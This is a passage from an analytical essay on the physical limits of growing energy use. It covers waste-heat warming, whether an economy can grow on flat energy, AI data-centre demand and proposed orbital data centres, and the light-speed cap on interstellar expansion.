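| 85 degrees (water boils) | 432 | 220,000 TW | 930 years | 460 years |

Balbi and Lingam take their 6-degree figure from ecological simulations in which rapid warming of that size caused a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. At 12 degrees, heat stress would make large parts of Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. Mullan and Haqq-Misra use the 12-degree figure to update von Hoerner's estimate, and find that warming would reach that level in 2370 with 2 percent growth. Warming of 42 degrees would bring Earth to about 330 K, where climate models predict a "moist greenhouse", in which a planet may lose much of its water.

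The formula probably understates the warming. It holds the albedo and the greenhouse effect fixed, but a warmer Earth has less ice to reflect sunlight and more water vapour to trap infrared. Balbi and Lingam tested it against a climate simulation of the United States and western Europe in 2100. The formula gave 0.36 degrees of warming, while the simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54. Budyko estimated that 1 percent more sunlight would warm Earth by 1.5 degrees, twice what the formula gives. At that sensitivity, 10 watts per square metre would cause about 6 degrees of warming instead of 3, but each threshold would arrive only 35 years sooner at 2 percent growth.

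Heat also stops growth long before fuel does. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that Earth reaches the boiling point of water after 10/*r* years, where *r* is the growth rate, or 500 years at 2 percent. They seem to have started from about 255 K, the temperature Earth would have with no greenhouse effect. Starting from 288 K gives the 460 years in the table. By then humanity would have burned about 0.002 percent of the deuterium in the sea.

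### A thousand years, and three ways it could go

Balbi and Lingam conclude that a planet becomes uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if its civilisation's energy use grows by about 1 percent a year. They count from the start of exponential growth, which they place around 1800 for humanity, when the world used about 0.7 TW. Counting from that start, their formula gives about 970 years to 6 degrees of warming and about 1,180 years to the moist greenhouse. The 1,000-year figure therefore fits the collapse of ecosystems better than the loss of the oceans.

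The paper's estimate of the highest level a planet-bound civilisation could reach on Gray's version of the Kardashev scale, 0.85 to 0.9, also looks wrong. A level of 0.9 is 1,000 TW, or 2 watts per square metre, which by the paper's own formula warms Earth by only 0.6 degrees. Astronomers usually express the limits of a star's habitable zone, the range of distances at which a planet can have liquid water, as multiples of the sunlight that Earth receives. The equation gives the published numbers if those multiples are not converted to watts. Converting them raises the maximum for a star like the Sun to about 1.17, and the longest a civilisation could last at 1 percent growth from about 600 years to about 1,350. The correction doesn't affect the warming formula, and 1,350 years is still very short compared with the 4 billion years that life has existed on Earth.

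They describe three paths for a civilisation in this position. It can keep growing past the planet's limits and die out. It can slow its growth to zero or even reduce its energy use. Or it can move some of its activity into space, where it can produce and shed heat over a much larger area than its planet's surface.

The first path requires energy use to keep rising while the planet becomes unlivable, which is hard to believe. Famine, migration and ruined industry would cut energy use well before the last people died. Balbi and Lingam allow for this under the second path, suggesting that a collapse short of extinction could hold growth down and so prolong a civilisation's life. If many civilisations did die out young, few would exist at any one time, which would partly answer the Fermi question.

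Slower growth postpones every threshold, but growth without a ceiling eventually reaches them all. The third path, expanding into space, has a timing problem if it means new homes for people. Balbi and Lingam estimate that making another planet habitable could take up to 100,000 years, and that reaching the nearest stars with chemical rockets would take about as long. Putting energy collectors and machines in orbit requires neither a habitable planet nor interstellar travel.

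### Sunlight, sunshades and heat pumps

Solar power gets round part of the limit, because sunlight that Earth absorbs turns into heat whether or not it passes through a panel first. Panels add heat only where they are darker than what they cover, since they then absorb light that Earth would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam express the added heat as

*Q*ₛ = *P* × (*A* − *A*ₛ)/(1 − *A*ₛ)

*P* is the power collected and *A*ₛ is the albedo of the panels. With perfectly black panels and an Earth that reflects 30 percent of sunlight, each watt collected adds 0.3 watts of heat. A civilisation could therefore use about three times as much solar power as nuclear power for the same warming. Panels as reflective as the rest of Earth would add no heat.

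Solar power's advantage over nuclear power shrinks with realistic panels. If panels turn a fifth of the light they absorb into electricity, each useful watt requires five watts of absorbed light and adds up to 1.5 watts of heat. A nuclear plant that is one-third efficient adds 3 watts of heat per useful watt. Solar power can therefore supply about twice as much energy for the same added heat, which allows 35 more years of growth at 2 percent a year.

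Solar power also has a limit. At 2 percent growth, demand would equal all the sunlight reaching Earth about 450 years from now, and by then black panels covering the whole planet would have warmed it by about 27 degrees. Do the Math estimates that covering all land with panels of 20 percent efficiency would supply about 7,000 TW, which demand would reach in about 290 years. Mirrors or collectors in space could bring in more energy, but it would add heat to Earth, as nuclear power does.

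A civilisation could also offset its waste heat by blocking sunlight, with reflective particles in the upper atmosphere or shades in orbit. Mullan and Haqq-Misra reply that this would use power and that a limit would remain. Earth absorbs 238 watts per square metre from the Sun, so a civilisation that blocked all sunlight could release the same amount of heat without warming the planet, though Earth would be dark and have no plants. At 2 percent growth, it would reach that level in about 430 years.

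An economist suggested to Murphy that technology might pipe or beam the heat away. Murphy answered that lasers and radio waves carry high-grade energy, while waste heat is low-grade and little of it can be turned back into useful energy. Heat pumps could in principle concentrate it in very hot radiators, which shed far more heat per square metre than the ground does. But pumping heat from 288 K to radiators at 600 K takes at least as much energy as the heat being moved, and the radiators must shed that energy too. If such radiators covered 1 percent of Earth's surface and nothing above them blocked the infrared, they would dispose of about 35 watts per square metre, averaged over the whole surface, beyond the heat of the pumping. Growth of 2 percent a year would use up this large gain within a few more decades or centuries, depending on how much of the planet people were willing to cover.

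### Whether an economy can grow on level energy

Murphy thinks that if energy use has to stop growing, the economy must stop growing too, and fairly soon. His main argument is that if output grows while energy use stays flat, energy's share of spending shrinks towards zero, which he finds absurd for a necessity in limited supply.

Murphy doesn't expect efficiency gains to keep the economy growing indefinitely once energy use levels off. Electric motors are already 80 to 90 percent efficient, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the physical limit for white light. If lighting keeps improving at its historical pace, it will reach that limit before the end of this century. Some of the apparent separation between economic output and energy use is also an accounting effect, since a country that moves its factories abroad uses less energy at home. In the outcome Murphy considers more realistic,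 activities that need few physical resources grow from half of the economy to a ceiling, which he sets at 75 percent for illustration. The whole economy can then at most double after physical growth ends.

Murphy had made the case earlier in *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist* (2012), a dialogue based on a dinner conversation with an economics professor. He wrote it down from memory and warns on Do the Math that it is lopsided in favour of his own points. In the dialogue, he puts energy at roughly 10 percent of GDP, the total value of what an economy produces, and asks how low that share could go. The economist first says there is no lower limit, then settles on 1 percent. Murphy concludes that the other 99 percent can then no longer grow in real terms, because any further growth would raise the price of energy in proportion and be only inflation.

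Even if energy's share of the economy cannot fall below some floor, the economy can keep growing for a long time. If energy use and its price stay level, the share falls from 10 percent to 1 percent only when the economy has grown tenfold, which takes about 115 years at 2 percent a year. A floor of 0.1 percent allows another tenfold increase, over another 115 years.

The step from a minimum share to an end of growth is also a mistake, as the economist Robin Hanson showed on his blog, in *Murphy on Growth Limits*. He used a standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas function:

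*U* = *E*^*a* × *N*^(1 − *a*)

*U* is how well off people are, *E* is energy and *N* is everything else. In a competitive market, people who value things this way spend the fraction *a* of their income on energy, however large *N* becomes. Suppose *a* is 10 percent, energy stays fixed and everything else grows tenfold. Then *U* rises by a factor of 10^0.9, or about 8. Energy becomes ten times as expensive relative to other things but still takes 10 percent of income. This price rise reflects real growth rather than inflation, because people have ten times as much of everything else.

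Hanson's formula assumes that people can replace energy with other things fairly easily, and much depends on that. Economists also use formulas in which replacement is harder. One of them is

*U* = 1/(0.1/*E* + 0.9/*N*)

Energy again starts at 10 percent of spending. If *E* stays at 1 and *N* rises from 1 to 10, *U* rises only to 5.3 and energy takes 53 percent of income. However large *N* becomes, *U* never passes 10. Growth does end in this case, but with energy's share of spending approaching 100 percent, whereas Murphy describes energy becoming almost free. Energy's share of spending jumped after the oil price rises of the 1970s and later fell back, so replacing energy seems to be hard over a few years and easier over decades. Nobody knows how easy it would be over centuries.

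The economist Noah Smith made another objection to the price argument on his blog Noahpinion. He points out that air is essential to all economic activity and fixed in amount, yet it is free and nobody tries to buy it all. A buyer who tried would drive up the price until he had to stop, and would then be unlikely to sell at a profit. Smith is right that buying up the whole supply rarely works, but the comparison with air is weak. Air is free because there is far more of it than anyone needs, whereas energy under a binding limit would be scarce and people would pay for it.

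How scarce energy would be depends on the level at which its use stops growing, which neither side works out. If it stops at the 5,100 TW that would warm Earth by 3 degrees, each of 10 billion people would have about 510,000 watts, some 46 times what a person in a rich country uses now. In the dialogue, Murphy says that producing each calorie of food takes about ten calories of energy, which comes to roughly 1,200 watts a person. Food would then need about a four-hundredth of the supply, and could plausibly be very cheap. If energy use instead stopped at today's 20 TW, feeding everyone that way would take about half of it, and the necessities could not become almost free. Murphy expects energy use to peak within decades, as fossil fuels decline, and never to get near the heat limit. His price argument is much stronger in that case than if growth continues until heat stops it.

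The two sides are closer on the very long run. Murphy concedes at the end of the dialogue that life could go on improving with energy and GDP both fixed, perhaps for thousands of years, though he doubts it could improve by 2 percent a year. Hanson also expects growth to end, because better designs bring smaller and smaller gains. He calculates that at 4 percent a year, life would be a billion times better after 529 years. Taken literally, that means people would give up half of what they value in life now for a one-in-two-billion chance of living then, and he doesn't think human desires work like that. Smith thinks growth will stop when people are satisfied, perhaps because they have learned to change their own desires. Hanson and Smith both trace the end of growth to human wants rather than to a ceiling on energy.

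### What the limit leaves open

Whatever happens to the economy, energy use on Earth's surface has to level off, probably below 20,000 TW if people are to go on living there. That allows at most a thousandfold increase, which would take about 350 years at 2 percent annual growth. Mullan and Haqq-Misra reach their date of about 2500 for a move off Earth by assuming that energy use does not level off. They also plot a curve that fits the historical data adequately and levels off at 63 TW, in which case waste heat never becomes important.

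If demand keeps growing, the energy use has to move off Earth, but machines could do that without people, for example by computing in orbit or smelting metal on Mercury. People would have to move too only if they needed to use more energy near them than Earth can shed as heat, which for 10 billion people begins at hundreds of thousands of watts each. A much larger population would reach that limit at a lower use per person, but the case for settlement would then rest on the number of people rather than on heat.

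## AI data centres and the plan to move them into orbit

People who expect energy use to grow much faster than its long-run 2 percent a year now mostly point to computing, because demand for it may never level off. We can first test that idea against measurements from data centres, the buildings full of computers that store files, run websites and increasingly run artificial intelligence (AI).

### What data centres use now

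Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17 percent more than in 2024. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, published these figures, its latest for a full year, in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026). A terawatt-hour is a trillion watts sustained for one hour, so 485 TWh over a year is an average of 55 billion watts, or 55 gigawatts (GW).

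World electricity consumption in 2025 was 28,600 TWh, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). Data centres used about 1.7 percent of it, an average of 55 GW. But most of the energy people use isn't electricity. Data centres used less than 0.3 percent of humanity's total of 20 TW, or perhaps twice that counting the heat that power stations lose.

Total electricity use grew by only 3 percent in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Data centres' use grew by 17 percent, but from a small base, so it added only about 70 TWh, roughly a twelfth of the total increase. Buildings accounted for nearly 45 percent of the increase, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. That category includes appliances, air conditioners, heat pumps and some data centres.

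In its 2026 report on AI, the IEA expected data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3 percent of the world's electricity. *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (Euronews, 2026) reported that by November the agency's central projection was roughly 1,000 TWh, or 114 GW. Air conditioning has a larger part in the agency's outlook. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, for the climate website Carbon Brief, reports that cooling drives 40 percent of the next decade's rise in useful energy, which measures the service delivered rather than the fuel burned. Most households in hot, poorer countries still have no air conditioner, so demand for cooling can grow for a long time. It should level off once they have one, but demand for computing may not.

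Electricity use in AI-focused data centres grew by 50 percent in 2025. The IEA expects it to triple between 2025 and 2030, an average of about 25 percent a year. Fewer than 100 large AI projects have a combined demand of 50 GW, according to the agency's November outlook, as reported by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026). That is about Britain's peak demand, and nearly as much as all the world's data centres draw on average today.

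### A century of growth in computing

In 2021, before the boom in AI chatbots, the astronomers Greg Laughlin and Fred Adams and two colleagues circulated a working paper, *On the Energetics of Large-Scale Computation using Astronomical Resources*. According to Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021), the paper argues that if computing keeps growing exponentially, in roughly a century it will need more power than all life on Earth uses. At about the same time, it would need all the sunlight that reaches the planet.

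Photosynthesis captures something like 130 TW, less than a thousandth of the 173,000 TW of sunlight that Earth intercepts. The paper put computing's power use at 2 × 10⁻⁷ of that sunlight, or about 35 GW. To match all of the sunlight in a century, computing's power use would have to grow five-millionfold, or about 15 percent a year (ln(5,000,000)/100). At that rate, it would pass photosynthesis about 50 years before it matched the sunlight.

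Laughlin, Adams and their colleagues count living cells as computers too, because they copy the information in DNA. They estimate that the biosphere performs about a million times as much computation as all human devices, and does so about ten times as efficiently. They also calculate that artificial computing could become more than ten million times as efficient as it was when they wrote. But if computation kept growing by 15 percent a year and efficiency stopped improving after a ten-millionfold gain, that gain would delay the shortage by only about 107 years.

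They see no easy way to avoid the shortage on Earth, because they think economic growth depends on growth in computing, and stopping the growth in computing would require a different kind of economy. They also argue that any superhuman AI would have to arrive and transform civilisation before the shortage sets in. This deadline is a weak constraint at today's level of use, since computing still needs only about three ten-millionths of the sunlight.

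The paper's own proposal, meant for a far more advanced civilisation, uses old stars. Late in life, stars lighter than about nine Suns shed their outer layers in a wind rich in carbon dust, which the civilisation would turn into a vast cloud of computers powered by the star. This can't relieve a shortage due in a century, because the Sun won't reach that stage for billions of years.

### Nachtrieb and Smith's five limits

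Nachtrieb and Smith reach a similar conclusion from recent data. They report that AI's electricity use has grown by 12.7 percent a year since 2015 and by 15 percent a year over the last five years. They project that by about 2050 AI will use as much electricity as everything else combined, after which its growth rate would mainly determine how fast the world's electricity use grows.

They then calculate when growing demand would meet each of five limits. Each date follows from the formula for growth times given earlier, which they write as

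*t* = *k* / *r*

For most of the limits, *k* is ln(*F*), where *F* is the limit divided by present demand. Sunlight reaching Earth is about 8,650 times present energy use, and ln(8,650) is 9.1. At 15 percent growth, demand matches it in 9.1/0.15, or about 60 years.

The table gives their results for 15 percent growth and applies the same formula to 2 percent growth. The last column also uses 15 percent growth, but starts from data centres' actual use in 2024 instead of all human energy use.

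| Limit | *k* at 15 percent | All energy grows 2 percent a year | All energy grows 15 percent a year | Only data centres grow 15 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand matches all sunlight reaching Earth | 9.1 | 450 years | 60 years | 100 years |
| Waste heat brings Earth's surface to boiling point | 10.0 | 500 years | 67 years | 107 years |
| Deuterium in the oceans runs out | 22.0 | 1,000 years | 147 years | 187 years |
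| Demand matches the Sun's whole output | 30.6 | 1,530 years | 204 years | 244 years |
| Expansion would have to outpace light | 35.5 | 2,080 years | 237 years | 277 years |

Demand reaches the fixed limits in decades instead of centuries entirely because it grows faster. Growth of 15 percent is 7.5 times the rate of 2 percent, so demand gets there 7.5 times sooner.

Nachtrieb and Smith take their growth rate of 15 percent a year from a small sector but apply it to all the energy humanity uses, 633 exajoules a year. Their published dates therefore require the energy used by cars, steelworks and home heating to start growing at 15 percent immediately. The sector used about 1.5 exajoules in 2024, about 420 times less. Starting from that figure delays every date by ln(420)/0.15, or about 40 years. The delay is large for the first two limits and minor for the last two, and from either starting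 point demand outgrows the planet within little more than a century.

They also simulate the two kinds of demand separately, with 2 percent growth for ordinary uses and 15 percent for AI. In the simulation, solar panels cover the land by about 2100 and the deuterium runs out in 2200. But the simulation leaves out their own heat limit. According to the last column of the table, burning that much fuel on Earth would have boiled the oceans about 70 years before the deuterium ran out.

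### Whether the 15 percent can last

The sector they call AI appears to be all data centres. They put AI's share of the world's electricity at 1.5 percent in 2024, but Space Daily's *The energy debate around AI keeps anchoring on the watt-hours* (2026) gives that share for all data centres, which used 415 TWh that year, much of it for video, web pages and company databases. The chart they take their growth rates from also shows the capacity of all data centres.

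This overstates how much electricity AI uses but understates how fast its use is growing. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projects that electricity use will grow about 15 percent a year from 2024 to 2030 for all data centres, and 30 percent a year for the specialised servers that mainly run AI. An official forecast therefore supports 15 percent annual growth for the next few years, but not for the next two centuries.

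Their date for AI to match all other electricity use is also somewhat early. If AI starts with 1.5 percent of electricity use and grows by 15 percent a year while the rest grows by 2 percent, the two are equal after ln(98.5/1.5)/0.13, or about 32 years, in 2056. AI would take until about 2070 to match all other energy use, including electricity.

Any sector whose electricity use grows faster than the total will eventually account for most of it if one extends the trend far enough. Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) reports that electricity use by electric vehicles rose by 38 percent in 2025, more than twice the rate for data centres. Extending that trend would have electric cars using most of the world's electricity within a few decades, which nobody expects because people will buy only so many cars and drive them only so far. Growth figures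 can't show whether demand for computing will level off in the same way, so extrapolating AI's growth requires some other reason to think it won't.

Data-centre growth would reach a financial limit before an energy limit. The 金融界 article puts worldwide investment in data centres at $565 billion in 2025, about half a percent of a world economy of roughly $115 trillion. If each new watt of capacity kept costing the same, spending would have to rise by 15 percent a year too. With the economy growing by 3 percent a year, spending on data centres would equal the entire economy in about 44 years, sooner than any date in the table. Growth of 15 percent a year could last only if data centres became much cheaper or the economy grew almost as fast as they did.

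AI might itself create that faster economy. Nachtrieb and Smith cite work by Turliuk and Sterman on feedback loops in which AI raises output per person, and the higher output pays for more AI. The IEA expects a much smaller effect. It estimates that growth due to AI would make world energy demand in 2035 between 1 and 4 percent higher than it would otherwise be, partly because the gains come mainly in rich countries' office work, which uses little energy. That estimate adds up productivity gains on existing tasks, so it doesn't cover a world in which AI systems do the research, and robots the construction, needed for their own expansion. Sustained growth of 15 percent probably requires something like that.

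Smith works for Blue Origin, which has announced plans for data centres in orbit and stands to gain if people accept the paper's conclusion that collecting solar power in space is "the obvious next step". The company's interest doesn't affect the algebra, which anyone can repeat, but it is a reason to look hard at the choice of growth rate, on which all the short dates depend.

### The brakes they concede

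Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow AI down before it reaches a physical limit. The most important is the price of electricity, which is the main running cost of AI. If supply lags behind demand, AI services become less profitable and companies build less. They also mention efficiency, since AI already helps to design better chips.

They expect the industry to shift from training models, which takes enormous bursts of power, to running them, which takes far less per task. The evidence so far suggests that this will not slow the growth in energy use much. The IEA finds that generating video, reasoning at length and acting as an autonomous agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as writing a short text.

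The remaining limit they describe is a shortage of text for training models. The useful supply would run out by 2032, according to one estimate they cite. Developers have improved their models partly by training them on more human writing. A shortage would therefore make ever-larger training runs less worthwhile, but it wouldn't limit how often people use the finished models.

The simulation includes none of these checks on growth. Nachtrieb and Smith set both growth rates in advance as constants, so high prices or scarce chips cannot change them.

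The IEA already sees physical bottlenecks slowing construction. Companies building data centres wait years for a grid connection, gas turbines and transformers are in short supply, and the agency expects the shortage of fast memory for AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. The companies can no longer fund all of this themselves, so growth also depends on what investors expect to earn. The IEA thinks these obstacles have made the fastest near-term scenarios less likely, but that investment in removing them could push demand after 2030 above its central projection. They therefore seem more likely to delay growth than to stop it.

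### Efficiency and rebound

According to the IEA, better chips and software have recently cut the energy needed for a given AI task at least tenfold a year. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres still rose by 50 percent in 2025.

Economists call this kind of response rebound. When a service needs less energy it becomes cheaper, and people use more of it. Rebound usually cancels part of the saving. If use rises by more than efficiency improves, it cancels all of it, and total energy use goes up. Suppose the energy per task is *e*, and the number of tasks people want rises as *e* falls, in proportion to *e*^(−*η*). Total energy use is the number of tasks multiplied by the energy for each, so it is proportional to

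*e*^(1 − *η*)

Better efficiency reduces total use if *η* is below 1 and increases it if *η* is above 1. If *e* falls tenfold and total use rises 1.5-fold, then 10^(*η* − 1) = 1.5, so *η* is about 1.18.

This figure overstates pure rebound. The models also became more capable in the same year, and people would have used them more even at the old cost. The IEA notes that major providers reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue. Much of the extra energy also went into kinds of work that hardly existed before. The IEA calculates that if every ordinary web search became a simple AI text query, those queries would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 percent of what data centres use.

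AI shows that energy use can rise even as efficiency improves very quickly, at least while a technology is new and people are still finding uses for it. This counts against the hope that efficiency alone will level off demand, but the rebound, the extra use that greater efficiency encourages, may not stay this strong. Lighting and home heating also became far more efficient, and people in rich countries eventually had about as much of both as they wanted. Efficiency gains can't continue forever either, because physics sets a minimum energy for each operation. Once engineers came near that minimum, energy use would have to grow as fast as computing did.

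### A million satellites

On 30 January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses satellites' use of radio, for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. SpaceX said the purpose was to "accommodate the explosive growth of data demands driven by AI" (Fortune, 2026). The FCC's public notice on the application quotes SpaceX as calling the system a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization" (FCC, 2026).

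Moving AI data centres into orbit would be a very small step towards a Type II civilisation. The spacecraft physicist Slava Turyshev, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, has analysed satellites that each supply 100 kilowatts. A million of them would supply 100 GW, somewhat less than the IEA expects data centres on the ground to use in 2030. If data centre demand grew by 15 percent a year, it would rise by more than that amount in about five years. A Type II civilisation uses about four million billion times as much power. On Sagan's decimal version of the Kardashev scale, an extra 100 GW would raise humanity's rating by 0.0002, from 0.7301 to 0.7303.

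The main attraction of orbit is steady sunlight. A satellite that follows the line between day and night on Earth is almost never in shadow, so it needs few batteries and its panels produce far more energy than they would on the ground. In *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) of the research group Forethought find that the economics depend almost entirely on the price of launch, which they put at about $1,500 per kilogram now. At roughly $250, solar power in space would cost the same as constant off-grid power on Earth, and at around $50 it would be cheaper than any source on Earth. Launch prices would fall that far only if SpaceX's new rocket, Starship, became as reusable as its older Falcon rockets.

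Parrack and Moorhouse expect orbital data centres to provide no meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030, but to compete on cost within three to five years if Starship's development stays on track. Their forecast assumes that AI does not transform the economy first. Musk has claimed that space will be the cheapest place to put AI within two or three years.

Turyshev's preprint of November 2026 gives a much less hopeful picture, mainly because of weight. Tomaswick (2026), in *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers*, reports the preprint's figures for a one-megawatt data centre, about the size of a small commercial server room. It would need 5,640 square metres of solar panels and 2,500 square metres of radiators to shed its heat. It would weigh 34 to 59 tonnes, including its frame, thrusters and shielding.

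Parrack and Moorhouse conclude that cooling data centres in orbit is manageable and could even cost less than on Earth, although it is the part of the plan that people most often call impossible. A vacuum has no air to carry heat away, so a satellite can only radiate it. Turyshev's radiators shed 400 watts per square metre, about what one face of a panel at room temperature gives off. They take up less than half the area of his solar panels, which is consistent with cooling being physically manageable. Hotter surfaces radiate much more. An ideal panel at 60 °C that radiated from both faces would shed more than three times as much per square metre as Turyshev's, though sunlight and heat from Earth would reduce this somewhat.

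The harder disagreement is over cost. Turyshev notes that an advanced data centre on Earth costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, a satellite matches that only if building and launching it cost $250 to $1,000 per kilogram in total. A dedicated Falcon 9 launch alone now costs about $3,360 per kilogram. Parrack and Moorhouse's threshold of $250 per kilogram covers only launch. At that price, launching 40 kilograms would cost $10,000, which is the full cost per kilowatt at the low end of Turyshev's range and a quarter of the cost at the high end.

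Turyshev's weight estimates also make it harder to recover the launch cost through cheaper power. His panels and radiators weigh about 30 kilograms per kilowatt, which would cost $7,500 to launch at $250 per kilogram. On Earth, a kilowatt of electricity for five years costs about $4,400 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Orbit would break even at $250 per kilogram only if the equipment were much lighter than Turyshev assumes or power on Earth were expensive. At $50 per kilogram the launch would cost $1,500, and orbit could be cheaper even with his weights if the panels themselves were cheap.

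The number of launches is a separate obstacle. Turyshev estimates that meeting five years of growth in American demand, 17 to 46 GW, would take 170,000 to 461,000 satellites of about 5 tonnes each. A Falcon 9 could carry at most four, so even 170,000 satellites would require 42,500 launches over the five years, or about 163 a week. Tomaswick's article gives a total of almost 9,000 launches, but that is close to the number needed each year. A million such satellites would weigh 5 million tonnes. If each lasted five years and a Starship carried 100 tonnes, SpaceX would need 27 launches a day just to replace them.

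In both analyses, difficult repairs and slow communications limit what the satellites could do. Failed chips would be hard to replace in orbit, and Parrack and Moorhouse estimate that operators might need about 38 percent more supporting hardware over five years to compensate. Turyshev adds that radiation steadily degrades chips and solar panels, and forces computers to spend time correcting errors. He finds that laser links to the ground, which clouds block, would average only 13 to 26 gigabits per second. That is too slow to move the data for training large models. But a written answer needs only a few thousand bits per second, so one link could carry millions of answers at once. This fits Parrack and Moorhouse's view that orbital data centres would at first run finished models rather than train new ones. Turyshev sees a near-term use in processing images from other satellites, which would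 avoid sending the raw images to the ground.

### Expansion without settlers

Orbital data centres would count as expansion into space, even though they would stay close to Earth. Much of the sunlight they collected would otherwise have missed the planet, and nearly all their waste heat would go straight into space. If computing turns out to be what drives energy demand up, orbital data centres could let computing grow past Earth's heat limit while its users stay on the ground.

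Parrack and Moorhouse see the case for moving AI data centres into orbit as cheaper energy and, for now, fewer delays over permits. A company that moved its computers for those reasons would be choosing a cheaper site, as an aluminium smelter does when it moves near a hydroelectric dam. The plan isn't a response to a shortage of energy on Earth, at least yet. Data centres use less than 0.3 percent of the energy humanity already produces. Parrack and Moorhouse argue that power is not a fundamental limit on AI even in the near term, because manufacturers can build more gas turbines and companies can combine gas with solar panels and batteries, at a higher price.

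In its application, quoted by Wccftech, SpaceX says the satellites will help by "ensuring humanity's multi-planetary future amongst the stars". Nachtrieb and Smith expect computing in space to become the "digital backbone for lunar settlements". The satellites could help settlers by paying for a large fleet of cheap rockets, which would lower the cost of sending people to the Moon or Mars. But they would carry no crew, and their customers would receive the results on Earth by laser or radio.

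## Settling other stars and the speed of light

Collectors around the Sun could let energy use grow far past Earth's heat limit. At 2 percent a year, demand would match the Sun's whole output in about 1,530 years, and any further growth would have to draw on other stars. The galaxy has about 100 billion of them, but light takes years to travel from one to the next, and nothing travels faster than light. This limits how fast a civilisation can add new stars, so exponentially growing demand would soon exceed their output.

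### How fast the frontier has to move

Suppose a civilisation uses all the starlight inside a sphere of radius *X* around its home, and that stars lie evenly through the surrounding space. The sphere's volume is proportional to *X*³, so the available power is too, and doubling the radius gives eight times the power. If the frontier moves outwards at speed *v*, the radius grows each year by the fraction *v*/*X*, and the volume by three times that fraction. For power to grow at rate *r*, 3*v*/*X* must equal *r*, which gives

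*v* = *rX*/3

The larger the sphere, the faster its frontier has to move. The required speed reaches the speed of light, *c*, when

*X* = 3*c*/*r*

If a civilisation's energy use is proportional to the volume of the sphere it has settled, it cannot keep growing at rate *r* once the sphere's radius exceeds 3*c*/*r*, because the sphere cannot expand faster than light. For growth of 1 percent a year, that radius is 300 light years.

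Nachtrieb and Smith call this the "Asimov Limit", after the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, and estimate when demand would reach it. As with their other limits, the time is *k*/*r*, but *k* is now the logarithm of the ratio of the sphere's starlight to present energy use. *k* falls from 43.6 at 1 percent growth to 35.5 at 15 percent, because faster-growing demand reaches the limit while the sphere is still small. They give no figure for 2 percent, but their equation gives 41.5.

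| Growth per year | Radius at the limit | Starlight inside, in Suns | Time from now to the limit | Time gained after using all the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 300 light years | about 450,000 | 4,360 years | 1,300 years |
| 2 percent | 150 light years | about 55,000 | 2,080 years | 550 years |
| 15 percent | 20 light years | about 130 | 237 years | 33 years |

The paper's text and its table of coefficients give different values of *k*. The text puts *k* at about 50 for a civilisation that spans the galaxy, which at 15 percent growth would mean 333 years instead of 237. Fifty doesn't match Kardashev's figure for a galaxy's output either, which is about 2 × 10^24 times what humanity uses now and makes *k* 56. The table's values, which are lower, are the ones that follow from the paper's equation.

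They also seem to assume every star is as bright as the Sun, although most nearby stars are red dwarfs, which are far dimmer. This matters little, because halving the starlight brings the limit forward by only 35 years at 2 percent growth.

The assumption that the frontier can move at the speed of light matters much more. If its top speed is *v*, the limit is at 3*v*/*r*, so a frontier moving at a tenth of light speed gets a tenth as far. The frontier also moves more slowly than the ships, because settlers must build up an economy before they can launch their own. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) gives the frontier's speed as the length of one hop divided by the travel time plus the time needed to build the next ship. A hop of 10 light years at a tenth of light speed takes 100 years. If each colony then needs 400 years before it can launch, the frontier advances 10 light years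 every 500 years, or 2 percent of light speed.

At that speed, growth of 2 percent a year hits its limit 3 light years from home. The nearest star is more than 4 light years away, so other stars would not help sustain the growth. For even the nearest star to help, the frontier would have to move at nearly 3 percent of light speed if demand grew by 2 percent a year, and at 21 percent of light speed if demand grew by 15 percent a year.

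### Growth after the limit

A civilisation that reaches the limit can go on expanding, but its growth rate has to fall. If its frontier has moved at light speed for *t* years, its radius is *ct* and its power is proportional to *t*³. The growth rate is then

3/*t*

That is 1 percent a year after 300 years, 0.1 percent after 3,000 years and 0.01 percent after 30,000.

The shape of the galaxy slows growth further, because most of its stars lie in a disc about 100,000 light years wide and only about 1,000 thick. Once the frontier has passed the top and bottom of the disc, settlers reach new stars only around the edge, and power grows with the square of the radius. The growth rate then falls to 2/*t*. Exponential growth could last until the whole disc was in use only if it were slower than about 0.003 percent a year, which means doubling about every 26,000 years.

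This rules out the second of Kardashev's dates. At 1 percent growth, he allowed 2,600 years for a civilisation to go from the output of one star to that of a galaxy. A civilisation expanding at the speed of light could reach only about a quarter of 1 percent of the area of the galaxy's disc in that time. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, puts the time needed to colonise the galaxy at between 1 million and 100 million years. Even if it took only 1 million years, power would grow by an average of 0.0025 percent a year, 1/400 of the rate Kardashev assumed.

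Once a civilisation has settled every star in our galaxy, the next large galaxy, Andromeda, is 2.5 million light years away. The expansion of the universe limits how far a civilisation can travel beyond Andromeda. Distances between widely separated galaxies are growing, and the growth is speeding up. Suppose these distances double at regular intervals. A ship or light beam that covers a certain share of the distance to a far galaxy in the first interval covers half that share in the second and a quarter in the third. The sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2, so even light can never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. *Accelerating Universe and Event Horizon* proves that such a limit exists in a universe whose expansion keeps accelerating, provided that the properties of whatever drives the acceleration stay constant.

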